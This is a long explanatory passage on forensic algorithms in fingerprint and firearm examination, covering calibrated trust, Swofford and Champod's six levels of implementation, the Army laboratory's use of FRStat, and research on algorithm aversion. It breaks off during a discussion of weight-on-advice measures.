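# Trust in forensic algorithms: how practitioners' experience should govern the level of automation

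## What do forensic algorithms do, and what is calibrated trust in one?

Forensic algorithms are computational methods that search, measure or evaluate forensic evidence. Most are used alongside examiners, the trained practitioners who compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample of known origin and report whether the two share a source. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, use the word "algorithm" broadly, for any evidence-based method of prediction, including a simple decision rule. They describe six levels of implementation, from no algorithm to an algorithm alone, and propose that laboratories move up these levels as practitioners gain experience with a tool and come to trust it. Whether this is sound advice depends on what the tools do and what it means for an examiner to trust one to the right degree.

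### How an examiner compares two prints

Fingerprint examination is a pattern-matching discipline, which *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* defines as a field where practitioners visually compare patterns or markings in two samples. One sample is usually a latent print, the impression a finger accidentally leaves on a surface. The other is an exemplar, a print taken on purpose, for instance at an arrest.

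Examiners conventionally work through four phases, abbreviated ACE-V: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. An expert group convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described them in 2012 in *The Report of the Expert Working Group on Human Factors*. During analysis, the examiner studies only the latent print and decides whether it has enough detail to compare. The examiner looks first at the overall flow of the ridges (a loop, a whorl or an arch), then at the paths of single ridges and the points where they end or fork, called minutiae. On a very good print, the edges of the ridges and the positions of the pores may also help. During comparison, the examiner views the latent print and the exemplar side by side. If one is a whorl and the other an arch, the examiner can rule out a match in a split second. Otherwise, the examiner picks a small group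 of features in the latent print and looks for the same group in the exemplar. During evaluation, the examiner reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. A second examiner, who may or may not know the first one's conclusion depending on the laboratory, then verifies the result.

Comparing fingerprints requires judgment. Skin stretches and fingers press unevenly, so two impressions of the same finger never match perfectly, and the examiner has to decide whether a difference is distortion or a real disagreement. Some examiners require a set number of shared features, such as eight or twelve, before they report an identification, and others use no number. Some rule out a match on a single difference that distortion cannot explain, while others discount apparent differences if there are enough similarities. The NIST group found little research that would quantify these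 tolerances. It also made the fair point that a subjective judgment can be a good one, since most people can tell a heavy book from a light one without scales.

Researchers can measure how accurate these judgments are by giving examiners pairs of prints whose true source the researchers know. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners gave 14,224 responses to pairs from searches of the FBI's database. When the prints came from different fingers, 0.2 percent of responses were false identifications, and one participant made most of those. When the prints came from the same finger, 4.2 percent of responses were false exclusions, and another third reached no conclusion because the examiner called the comparison inconclusive or judged the latent print to be of no value. Examiners are cautious, so they rarely identify the wrong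 person but fail to identify many true matches.

Cole and Sola (2025) explain in *First impressions matter* that finding that two prints correspond means little until one knows how rare the corresponding features are. For nearly a century, examiners assumed that above some threshold of detail only one area of skin in the world could fit, but nobody had derived that threshold from data.

### Searching, measuring and evaluating

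Algorithms enter this work at three points, and they do quite different jobs there.

The most familiar use of forensic algorithms is searching. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares a latent print with a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. Cole and Sola stress that, despite its name, an AFIS is a search aid, and that no vendor has marketed one as able to determine the source of a partial print from a crime scene. The Latent Evidence Section's *Technical Procedure for the SAFIS/FBI Databases* (2026), a working document from an American crime laboratory, directs the user to run the search and then manually verify the candidates before recording an identification.

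Search algorithms are now very good at ranking the right candidate first. According to NIST's *idemia+0008* (2026), a report card on an algorithm from the French company IDEMIA, that algorithm did so in 96.1 percent of searches, and the best of the 22 algorithms compared did so in 99.3 percent. These rates cover only searches where the person who left the print is in the database. If that person is absent, a system with no score threshold still returns a list of candidates, and in a very large database the top candidate's print may look alarmingly similar. *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* (Bécue and Champod, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers searched 245 simulated latent prints against nearly seven million people. About 15 percent of the searches turned up a close non-match among the first 100 candidates. The review also reports a test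 of 135 Chinese agencies on two such look-alikes, deliberately chosen as worst cases, which produced false identification rates of 15.9 and 28.1 percent. The 2025 study of FBI search results used a more ordinary mix of pairs and found no sign that the size of the database had increased the rate of false identifications.

A second kind of tool measures the quality of a trace. In March 2026 NIST announced the release of OpenLQM, which scores a fingerprint image from 0 to 100. An examiner with hundreds of prints from one scene can use the scores to pull out the most detailed ones first. OpenLQM is a new version of LQMetric, which a contractor built for the FBI. LQMetric's developers fitted it to quality labels supplied by fingerprint specialists, so although the software is more consistent than a human grader, it still partly reproduces human grading.

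The third use, evaluating the strength of a match, takes on the question of rarity directly. Forensic statisticians want the answer as a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(findings, if the prints share a source) / P(findings, if they come from different sources)

Suppose a comparison model gives a pair of prints a certain score. In trials on pairs of known origin, scores in that range turned up for 80 of every 100 pairs from the same finger and 1 of every 1,000 pairs from different fingers. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.001, or 800, which means that a score in that range is 800 times as probable if the prints share a source as if they do not. The odds that the suspect left the print are this ratio multiplied by the odds based on the rest of the evidence, though the ratio alone is easy to misread as odds of 800 to 1. If the rest of the evidence makes the suspect one of 10,001 equally likely people,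 the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and rise to 800 to 10,000, a probability of about 7 percent. If the odds had started at even, the same ratio would have raised the probability above 99 percent.

FRStat is one statistical tool for this purpose. The Defense Forensic Science Center, which serves the US military, made it available for free in the 2010s and testified about its results in court. The tool met resistance and, some years later, drew sustained technical criticism. Cole and Sola found that this kind of statistical reporting has had little effect on practice outside DNA analysis.

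The consequences of an algorithm's failure depend on its task. If a search misses the right person's prints, the examiner may never see them. A wrong quality score can give a usable print low priority. A wrong likelihood ratio can go straight into a report and give the court a misleading figure for the strength of the evidence.

### Trust, reliance and the match between them

The vocabulary for how people depend on such tools comes from human-factors research, much of it on pilots and plant operators. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does with the output. Trust affects reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because there is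 no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Operators' confidence in their own skill also affects reliance. An examiner may therefore praise a tool in a survey but ignore it in casework, or criticise it and still rely on it.

Reliance on automation can go wrong in two ways, misuse and disuse. Lee and See take these terms from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting what automation can do, as when some paper-mill operators refused to work with automated controllers. A small table can show the possibilities for a single forensic comparison.

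| | Examiner accepts the output | Examiner rejects or ignores the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Tool is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, the lower left-hand cell. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. In a fingerprint laboratory, an examiner with this bias would rely on the top candidate's rank or score instead of examining the ridges properly. The bias is a tendency that doesn't always result in over-reliance. If the tool is good, even an examiner with a strong bias will land in the upper left-hand cell most of the time, and nobody would notice a problem.

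Trust is calibrated when it matches what the tool can do. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines this strictly, as an exact correspondence between trust and performance, shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. This standard is easier to apply to a pattern of use than to a single case. Someone who correctly believes that a tool is right 99 times in 100, and acts on that belief, will eventually accept a wrong output. In the table, this is classed as over-reliance, even though the person's estimate of the tool was sound.

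Examiners need more than an accurate overall estimate of a tool's reliability. Lee and See add the idea of specificity, meaning how closely trust follows the particular function a tool is performing and the conditions of the moment. In an invented example, a tool processes 1,000 prints, of which 800 are clear and 200 smudged. It is right on 98 percent of the clear prints and 70 percent of the smudged ones, which makes 924 right answers and 76 wrong ones. An examiner who has learned that the tool is "about 92 percent reliable" has an accurate overall figure, but it is too low for clear prints and far too high for smudged ones, where 60 of the 76 errors occur. If the examiner accepts the output on clear prints and sets it aside on smudged ones, exposure to wrong outputs falls from 76 to 16. This also leaves 140 correct outputs unused, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how well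 the examiner does on smudged prints without help.

Real tools vary in this way. *MnCo2O4 spinel nanoparticles as a dusting powder*, a study of a new powder for developing fingerprints, used NFIQ 2, a quality algorithm trained on scanned and inked impressions, to score photographs of powdered prints. The algorithm's ranking broadly agreed with that of human assessors. On brushed steel, however, the reflective background reduced the contrast of the image. People easily discount such a background, and the assessors graded one of these prints as excellent, but the algorithm gave it a lower score.

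Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust: a tool's performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose for which its designers built it. An examiner could foresee trouble with prints on brushed steel by knowing what the training images looked like, but not from a long record of good scores on inked prints. Sometimes an examiner can also use the output to adjust trust from one search to the next. In the FBI Laboratory's own validation studies, which *Next Generation Identification system* summarises, the best indicator that the top fingerprint candidate was the right one was the gap between its score and the runner-up's.

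### Calibrated trust at the comparison microscope

*Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)* (Krishnan and Hofmann, 2021) applies calibrated trust to firearm examiners, who compare bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them. A rifled barrel scratches fine parallel lines into several bands around the bullet, called land engraved areas, or lands. The Ruger pistols in the paper's example leave six lands on each bullet. There are therefore 36 ways to pair a land on one bullet with a land on another, and if both bullets came from the same barrel, only six of those pairings, in one fixed sequence, should match.

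An examiner checks this by eye, rotating both bullets under a comparison microscope. The algorithm takes a cross-section of each scanned land near the base of the bullet and removes the grooves at either side and the curvature, leaving a jagged line called a signature. A random forest, a machine-learning model that pools the results of many decision trees, then turns several measures of similarity between two signatures into a score from 0 to 1. The algorithm uses the scores for pairs of lands to calculate a score for the pair of bullets.

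Few examiners have the statistical training to evaluate a number like that, and Krishnan and Hofmann think that explanations alone will not fix the problem. They propose an interface that shows the analysis in six layers, and the examiner opens each layer only after considering the previous one. The layers are, in order, the scores for whole bullets, the scores for pairs of lands, the aligned signatures, the positions of the grooves, the full cross-sections and the scans, which are closest to what examiners see in a microscope. No layer includes a recommendation, because the designers fear that examiners would either trust it blindly or disregard it completely.

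The examiner can also tick a box that frames the six pairs of lands that ought to score near 1 if the bullets match. In one illustration, five of the six do, but the sixth scores about 0.6, which is the examiner's cue to go further down the layers and look for a damaged land or a misplaced groove. In another example, two bullets from the same barrel got very low scores on two of the six pairs. Scans of the one pair that was investigated showed that the software had taken its cross-sections at different heights on the two lands. An examiner who can find that kind of fault has a reason to distrust one score without rejecting the method.

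Krishnan and Hofmann also recommend that examiners practise on several cases whose answers the organisers know, and learn those answers only after reaching their own conclusions. This seems the strongest part of the proposal, because it gives examiners feedback on the model and on themselves, and would let a laboratory count how many decisions fall in each cell of the table above.

The order of the layers is more questionable. Krishnan and Hofmann put the scores first partly to keep mental load low while examiners take in unfamiliar numbers, and partly because examiners who had already formed an opinion from the scans would be more likely to override the model. They expect examiners to read the scans in light of the scores and to find the scores hard to overrule without good cause. This protects against under-reliance when the model is right but risks automation bias when it is wrong. Swofford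 and Champod do the opposite at their lower levels, where examiners use the algorithm only after forming an opinion.

Krishnan and Hofmann argue from experiments in other settings and from their worked examples, and they report no test of whether examiners who use the interface develop better calibrated trust. They advise anyone who wants to use the method outside firearms to re-examine it step by step. Some care is needed even within firearms, because the bullets in their demonstration came from Ruger LCP barrels, which are manufactured differently from the Ruger P85 barrels used for the model's training data. An examiner who had practised only on P85 bullets would not yet have grounds for trusting the scores on LCP bullets as much.

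## What does the experience-based rule say?

Swofford and Champod's rule ties each move up a scale of automation to the examiners' experience and trust. A laboratory's place on the scale depends on whether the algorithm runs before or after the examiner forms an opinion, how far the reported conclusion depends on the output, and how the laboratory resolves disagreements between the examiner and the algorithm. The scale replaces the all-or-nothing choice that laboratories often see between examiner and software, which Swofford and Champod think has helped to produce a stalemate between scientists and practitioners.

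### The six levels

The scale covers fingerprints and other kinds of pattern evidence.

| Level | Examiner's role | Algorithm's role | When the algorithm runs | Who or what settles a conflict | What the conclusion rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0: No algorithm** | Evaluates the evidence | None | Never | No conflict can arise | Examiner's opinion |
| **1: Algorithm assistance** | Evaluates the evidence | Optional aid | After the opinion, if at all | The examiner | Examiner's opinion |
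| **2: Algorithm quality control** | Evaluates the evidence | Compulsory check | After the opinion | The laboratory's written procedures | Examiner's opinion, with the algorithm's support |
| **3: Algorithm informed evaluation** | Evaluates the evidence using the output | Informs the opinion | Before the opinion | The laboratory's written procedures | Algorithm's output, with the examiner's support |
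| **4: Algorithm dominated evaluation** | Oversees the procedure | Evaluates the evidence | In place of an opinion | The laboratory's written procedures | Algorithm's output |
| **5: Algorithm only** | None | Evaluates the evidence | In place of an opinion | No conflict can arise | Algorithm's output |

Most forensic disciplines apart from DNA analysis were at Level 0 when Swofford and Champod wrote. Searching a database with an AFIS does not move a laboratory above Level 0, because they treat searching and evaluation as separate tasks. This distinction overlooks that an examiner who works down an AFIS candidate list has seen a machine's ranking before forming any opinion, as happens at Level 3.

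Level 2 takes away the discretion that the examiner has at Level 1. At Level 1 the examiner decides whether to run the algorithm and what to make of the output, which stays out of the reported conclusion. At Level 2 the laboratory's procedures make running it compulsory and set a criterion, such as a minimum score, that the output must meet before the laboratory can report a particular conclusion. The main change comes at Level 3, where the output comes first and feeds into the opinion. From Level 3 upwards, the laboratory no longer has two separate assessments of the same comparison to check against each other, as it does at Level 2.

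Swofford and Champod name a drawback for every level. At Level 1, nothing stops an examiner from wrongly dismissing an output that conflicts with their own view. At Level 2, examiners can't use the output when they weigh the evidence, however informative it is. Level 3 still depends on subjective judgment. At Level 4, results vary less between examiners, but a court may be wary of an algorithm whose workings nobody can explain. At Level 5, the laboratory has no expert who could testify about the process.

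### When a laboratory may move up

At most levels, the conditions for use concern the practitioners. Level 1 may suit those who "have not had any prior experience with algorithms". Level 2 is for those with "some experience" and "reasonable trust in the output". At Level 3, they need "considerable experience" and must "have established trust in the output". At Level 4, they need "expert knowledge and experience" and established trust, and the technology must be "capable of this type of autonomy".

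Unlike the lower levels, Level 5 does not depend on examiners' experience, and it involves no examiners. It is for "high-performance algorithms and high-throughput operations", where the volume of work makes full automation necessary and the people affected have understood and accepted the benefits and risks.

Swofford and Champod advise a laboratory to choose a target level first, weighing what the available technology can do against the likely benefits and risks. It should then start at Level 1 and go through the levels in order until it reaches the target, which need not be Level 5. Level 1 should be a short pilot that gives examiners time to get used to the software and lets the laboratory see how it performs in real casework.

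Swofford and Champod admit that from a purely scientific point of view a laboratory should move quickly, since conclusions based on algorithms would be more objective and consistent. They favor going slowly because examiners and courts would resist a sudden change, and because examiners need time to learn enough to answer questions about the algorithm in court. They also conclude from research on people's reluctance to use algorithms, most of it from outside forensic science, that experts accept a tool more readily when it supplements their judgment. The rule is therefore largely meant to keep examiners from rejecting an algorithm that would help them, and the paper gives much less attention to examiners who might trust an algorithm too much.

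For fingerprints, they suggest aiming for Level 2 or Level 3. In 2021 they thought Level 4 was technically possible but likely to unsettle examiners, because the available algorithms ignored some of the features examiners use. They considered Level 5 impractical except for high-quality samples, such as comparisons between prints that were all taken deliberately. At Levels 2 and 3, examiners would still give their own opinions, with some measurements to support them. Training would cost less than at Levels 4 and 5, and courts would have less reason to hold long hearings about the software.

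This argument works better for Level 2 than for Level 3. Swofford and Champod expect fewer legal challenges because the algorithm would be "merely supplemental" to the evaluation. That describes Level 2, where the examiner has formed an opinion before anyone runs the software. At Level 3, according to their table, the conclusion is based on the algorithm's output and the examiner supports it. They also say courts are more likely to be concerned with the algorithm at Level 3 than at lower levels.

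### What the laboratory needs first

The levels apply only to algorithms that have passed validation and are ready for casework. Swofford and Champod set out seven quality-assurance requirements, or "pillars", for using an algorithm responsibly.

Three of them concern what people know. *Education* means a grounding in probability, statistics, uncertainty and logic. Examiners, lawyers and judges need it, and the public should have it too if possible. *Training* covers which features the particular algorithm uses, how it calculates the output, how the output changes with the input, and what kinds of samples its developers tested it on. If the software is a black box, examiners should at least understand these things in outline. *Competency* requires each examiner to pass a test against a minimum standard before using the algorithm in casework.

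Two requirements concern the algorithm's performance. For *validation*, the laboratory needs results from known-answer tests on samples that resemble casework in type, quality and condition. If the algorithm learned from data, the test samples have to be different from the training samples. The validation should also report how uncertain the measured error rates are. Swofford and Champod want outsiders to have the source code and the software so that they can run their own tests, or at the very least the software. *Verification* is a local check that the algorithm performs as expected in the hands of this laboratory's staff, under its own procedures. (It has nothing to do with the verification phase of ACE-V.)

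*Protocols* are written rules for what examiners may feed into the algorithm, when they should run it, how they should interpret and report the output, and what happens when the output conflicts with their opinion. *Monitoring* continues for as long as the algorithm is in use. The laboratory repeats its software checks in case an update has changed how the program runs, tests examiners' proficiency, and audits cases. It should be able to detect and correct problems.

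The experience condition applies in addition to testing, so examiners' enthusiasm for an algorithm can't make up for a failed validation. If the seven requirements are met, the condition can only hold a laboratory back, as when examiners still don't trust an algorithm that has passed every test.

The condition does little to prevent examiners from trusting an algorithm too much. Suppose an algorithm has passed validation on clear prints, and examiners who have seen it do well start using it on badly smudged ones. Their experience and trust easily satisfy the condition, so only the protocols, which should specify what kinds of prints examiners may enter, can prevent this.

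The order is also a little looser in practice than in the list. Henry Swofford managed the latent print unit of the United States Army Criminal Investigation Laboratory when it adopted FRStat, which he had helped to develop. In his doctoral thesis, *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination*, Swofford (2022) reports that the laboratory carried out its local verification on actual cases during the Level 1 pilot, after it had validated the tool, trained and tested its examiners and drafted its protocols. This seems a sensible use of Level 1, where a faulty output does not go into the reported conclusion, although it could still sway an examiner who chose to consider it.

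### One disagreement at four levels

Following one print through the levels makes them easier to compare. Suppose an examiner compares a smudged latent print with a suspect's exemplar and marks eight minutiae that agree. The pattern type and the ridge counts between the minutiae also agree. The examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints, and a second examiner independently reaches the same opinion.

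The algorithm, FRStat, compares the positions and angles of the marked minutiae and expresses the strength of the match as a ratio, much like a likelihood ratio. It does not use pattern type or ridge counts. For this print the ratio is 4, below the laboratory's threshold of 10. The Army laboratory chose 10 because it best balanced recognising true matches and rejecting false ones in validation.

**Level 1.** Running FRStat is optional, so the examiner may never find out that the ratio is 4. An examiner who runs it may decide the software has missed important detail and report the identification anyway, or may be worried enough to ask a colleague for another opinion. The reported conclusion does not include the ratio. Two examiners in the same laboratory could respond to the same output in opposite ways without breaking the rules.

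**Level 2.** The examiner has to run FRStat, and the ratio now affects the conclusion. Swofford describes how the Army laboratory distinguished an examiner's opinion, which belonged to the examiner, from the reported conclusion, which belonged to the laboratory. The laboratory would report an "Association", its replacement term for "identification", only if the ratio was at least 10 and two examiners thought the prints shared a source. If the ratio was 4, it would report a "Limited Association", but the case file would still record what the examiners thought.

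The examiner could also ask to enter more features. The laboratory normally accepted only features that the examiner had marked with reasonable confidence before seeing the exemplar and marked in the same place afterwards. This was to prevent the exemplar from influencing what the examiner saw in the latent print. If this rule had excluded two minutiae and another examiner independently marked the same two, the Quality Assurance Lead could allow them into the calculation. If the ratio then rose to 13, the laboratory would report an Association, and if it stayed below 10, a Limited Association.

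A ratio below 1 conflicted more sharply with the examiners' view, because it meant the correspondence was more probable if the prints came from different sources. These cases went straight to the Quality Assurance Lead, who looked for badly placed marks or an image beyond the software's limits. If there was such a fault, the laboratory corrected it and ran FRStat again if possible, and otherwise reported an association without statistical support. If there was no fault, it reported the comparison as inconclusive, even though two examiners had thought the prints matched.

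This version of Level 2 checks examiners only when they associate two prints. The Army laboratory ran FRStat after both examiners had decided that the prints shared a source, so its result could prevent an association from being reported but could never lead to one. If an examiner called a comparison inconclusive and FRStat would have scored it at 500, nobody would learn of the disagreement. Swofford's reason was that critics were mainly concerned about associations without measured support, and that FRStat was the wrong tool for dealing with mistaken exclusions. However, this check does not catch missed true matches, which were the more common error in the study of FBI searches.

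At **level 3**, the examiner sees the ratio of 4 before forming an opinion. Since 4 is below the threshold, the laboratory can't report an ordinary association, and if the examiner disagrees with the output, the laboratory follows its written procedures to settle the matter. But the examiner may not disagree, because seeing a low ratio first may lead them to interpret the smudged ridges less generously and call the comparison inconclusive. The laboratory couldn't tell whether the examiner had weighed the ratio sensibly or just deferred to it.

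FRStat also fits awkwardly at Level 3. The examiner has to find and mark the corresponding minutiae before the software can measure anything. Swofford thinks it nearly impossible for an examiner with years of traditional practice to do that without forming an opinion. With this tool, then, Level 3 might differ from Level 2 mainly in whether the examiner had written the opinion down first. Using FRStat at Level 3 would also create a lot of extra work, because examiners would have to mark features even on prints that obviously came from different fingers.

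At **Level 4**, the examiner gives no opinion about the source. The laboratory reports the conclusion its procedures assign to a ratio of 4, regardless of the agreement in pattern type and ridge counts. The examiner can object only that FRStat was unsuitable for this print, for example because the skin was too distorted, or that someone used it incorrectly.

The higher levels improve the outcome only if someone other than the suspect left the print, which the laboratory usually has no way of knowing in casework. In that case, Levels 2 to 4 weaken or block a false identification that Level 1 could have let through. But they weaken a correct identification if the suspect did leave the print. To choose sensibly between the levels, a laboratory needs to know how often each result happens with prints of this quality, and it can't learn that from the examiners' trust in FRStat.

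### The comparison with driving

Swofford and Champod modelled the six steps on a standard for driving automation, which the engineering body SAE International first published in 2014. The edition they cite, *J3016_201806 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), runs from no driving automation at Level 0 to full driving automation at Level 5. Both scales have their main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3.

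Swofford and Champod added the advice to move up one level at a time, which the driving standard does not support. SAE's own summary of its levels, *automated driving*, calls them "descriptive rather than normative" and says they "imply no particular order of market introduction". A manufacturer could therefore develop a Level 4 vehicle without selling a Level 3 one first.

Level 3 also means something different on the two scales. In a car, it is the first level at which the automated system does all the driving while it is engaged. At forensic Level 3, the examiner still evaluates the evidence and treats the algorithm's output as one factor. Someone who knew the driving levels would probably expect a Level 3 fingerprint laboratory to be more automated than it is.

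Swofford and Champod also use surveys of drivers to argue that people accept automation more readily if they keep some control. In a 2016 survey of 618 Americans by Schoettle and Sivak, 45.8 percent preferred a car with no self-driving ability, 38.7 percent a partly self-driving one and 15.5 percent a fully self-driving one. Almost all (94.5 percent) wanted a steering wheel and pedals or some other controls even in a fully self-driving car. Abraham and colleagues analysed 2,976 responses in 2017 and found that fewer people were comfortable with fully self-driving cars than a year earlier. In the meantime, the news had covered a fatal crash involving a highly automated driving feature.

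These figures are good evidence that people like to keep control, at least of their cars, but weak evidence for the sequential path. They record stated preferences and do not show whether drivers who get used to a little automation later trust more of it. The drop in comfort between the two years also suggests that one well-publicised failure can undo acceptance, whatever level of automation people have reached.

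Another of their sources on automated driving supports moving faster. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, compared a policy of allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. In nearly all the conditions RAND modelled, the early start saved more lives within 15 years, sometimes hundreds of thousands more. Forensic laboratories face a similar trade-off. If an algorithm would reduce errors at Level 3, every month that a laboratory spends at Level 1 waiting for its examiners to feel comfortable exposes suspects and victims to avoidable errors.

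### How much experience is enough?

Swofford and Champod don't say how many cases or months turn "some" experience into "considerable" experience, or how to test whether trust has become "reasonable". Two laboratory managers could both comply with the rule if one decided that examiners were ready for Level 2 after 20 cases and the other after 2,000.

It is also unclear whose experience counts. The conditions refer to practitioners as a group, but a laboratory at Level 3 will sometimes hire an examiner who has never used the algorithm. The competency test would show whether the new examiner could operate it correctly, but passing wouldn't provide the considerable experience that Level 3 is supposed to require. The rule doesn't specify whether that examiner should spend time at Level 1 while colleagues continue at Level 3.

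A similar problem arises when the software changes. The conditions for Levels 1 and 2 refer to experience with "algorithms" in general, and those for Levels 3 and 4 to experience with "the algorithm". The difference may only be loose drafting, but examiners who have used one comparison model for three years may know very little about its replacement's errors. The laboratory would have to check the new version under the monitoring requirement, but the conditions don't specify whether it should go back to Level 1.

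The word "established" raises a different difficulty, since trust can be firmly established without being calibrated.

Swofford and Champod were writing a roadmap for several disciplines, and a single figure for all of them would have been arbitrary. They offer the sequence as a proposal and say that decisions about how to use an algorithm will depend on the discipline and the context. Their later paper, *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (2022), refers to their earlier advice as "initial recommendations". It is based on interviews with 15 people, three each from among laboratory managers, prosecutors, defence attorneys, judges and academics, who were asked, among other things, what they would need in order to trust an algorithm. The interviewees were prominent in debates about forensic policy, so their views may not be typical, and the interviews did not test whether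 the sequence works.

Swofford reports that every group interviewed except the prosecutors was most concerned about transparency, validity and the danger that analysts and lay people would rely blindly on an algorithm's output. A rule that permits more automation as trust grows does not reduce that danger unless somebody also checks that the trust is justified.

A recommendation in Swofford's thesis would improve the rule. Swofford proposes that a standards body adopt the six levels internationally and that validation be tied to them, so that an algorithm might count as valid for Levels 2 or 3 but not for Levels 4 or 5. An independent authority would examine the evidence for the level at which the developer or laboratory intended to use the algorithm. This makes sense because the same error matters more at some levels than at others. If FRStat wrongly gives a true match a ratio of 0.6 at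 Level 2, the Quality Assurance Lead reviews the case. At Level 4, the wrong ratio may go straight into the report unless someone notices that the print was unsuitable. A laboratory would still begin at Level 1 and move up in order, but at each new level it would need evidence about the algorithm's performance as well as its examiners' trust.

The Army laboratory's experience suggests how short a pilot can be. It introduced FRStat in January 2017, spent nearly three months at what Swofford classes as Level 1 and moved to Level 2 in March. At Level 2 it included the ratio in its reports, which differs from the published description of that level. The laboratory wasn't testing the rule, because the six levels did not yet exist and Swofford applied the labels afterwards. The three months of use also don't fully explain why the examiners accepted FRStat, since they had spent about two years learning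 about probability and statistics and had helped to validate the tool.

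## Why do practitioners hesitate to rely on algorithms?

Swofford and Champod argue for moving slowly on the grounds that experts resist algorithms, but resist them less when they are introduced gradually and leave the experts some control. Psychologists began remarking on this resistance in the 1950s and later tested it in experiments, mostly with forecasts and estimates. The evidence from forensic laboratories comes largely from surveys and interviews, and the worries examiners describe there differ somewhat from those psychologists have tested.

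### Formulas against experts

The research began by comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts the same way every time. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) summarise the results in *Algorithm Aversion*. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas outperformed experts by an average of 10 percent. One reason, according to *In Praise of Computation* (2025), is that people, unlike formulas, are inconsistent.

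Experts were sceptical of Meehl's findings about them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that anecdotes like this one became received wisdom, and that decades passed before anyone tested experimentally whether people distrust algorithms.

A fingerprint examiner who resists a comparison model may not be making the same mistake as Meehl's clinicians. The examiner can use pattern type and ridge counts, which FRStat doesn't use, and examiners rarely identified the wrong person in the 2025 study of FBI searches. Resistance does harm only if the software is more accurate than the examiner on the prints being compared, and we can't determine that from research on parole violations.

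### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people acquire it by watching algorithms fail. In their first study, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They predicted how past business students had ranked in their class, using details from the students' real applications, such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

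One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. A second group saw the model's 15 predictions and the answers, a third saw both sets, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's for ten more students would determine their bonus.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, although it forecast better than the humans did. In the three studies that used this task, the human predictions had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's. The effect also appeared in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, where the human predictions had nearly twice the model's error. Some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, so Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found the effect again. It also appeared when people chose between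 the model and a stranger. Seeing human predictions go wrong did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

Across the five studies, 741 participants saw both the model and a human make forecasts. The model did better for 83 percent of them, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model perform did not always have a large effect. In the bigger airline study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, 63 percent bet on it if they hadn't seen it perform and 55 percent if they had.

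In the first study, participants in the control group expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time, while those who had watched only the model expected 28 percent. Judging from the bonuses, the real figure was about 18 percent. Experience made participants' estimates more accurate but their choices worse, because the right choice depended on whether the model was better than they were, and their own predictions came that close only about 14 percent of the time. An examiner could make the same mistake by correctly learning that a tool is less reliable than the vendor suggested and then wrongly concluding that they would do better without it.

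Watching the forecasters did not always improve people's estimates of the model's error either. In the bigger airline study, the control group guessed that the model would miss by 5.1 ranks on average, close to the true figure of about 4.3. Those who had watched both forecasters guessed 6.5.

Confidence in their own skill can also make people less willing to rely on an algorithm. In another study, some participants could earn the bonus by predicting within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of five. The easier target made them more confident in their own predictions but not in the model's, and fewer of them chose the model, even though it would still have earned them more.

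Errors have not driven people away from algorithms in every experiment. Logg and colleagues cite work by Dijkstra in which people judging logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computer system rather than a person, and still preferred the system after seeing it make mistakes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) provides the best support for leaving people some control. In three studies, people chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, and could earn more money if the forecasts were accurate. They were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

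This only loosely fits the lower implementation levels. At Level 1 the examiner can disregard the output completely, which is far more than a slight adjustment. At Level 2 the examiner can't alter the ratio, although the Army laboratory did let examiners ask to enter more features. Every adjustment that makes an examiner more comfortable may also bring back some of the inconsistency the laboratory wanted the algorithm to remove.

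### Professionals and advice

Expertise seems to make people less willing to use a formula. *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986) showed, according to Dietvorst and colleagues, that people who knew the subject well relied less on the rule and performed worse.

Logg and colleagues compared professionals with lay people more directly. In most of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a second estimate. The measure was how far they moved:

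weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 183 pounds, then changes the guess to 173 after being advised that he weighs 163, they have moved halfway to the advice and given it a weight of 50 percent. The weight is 0 percent if they ignore the advice and 100 percent if they adopt it.

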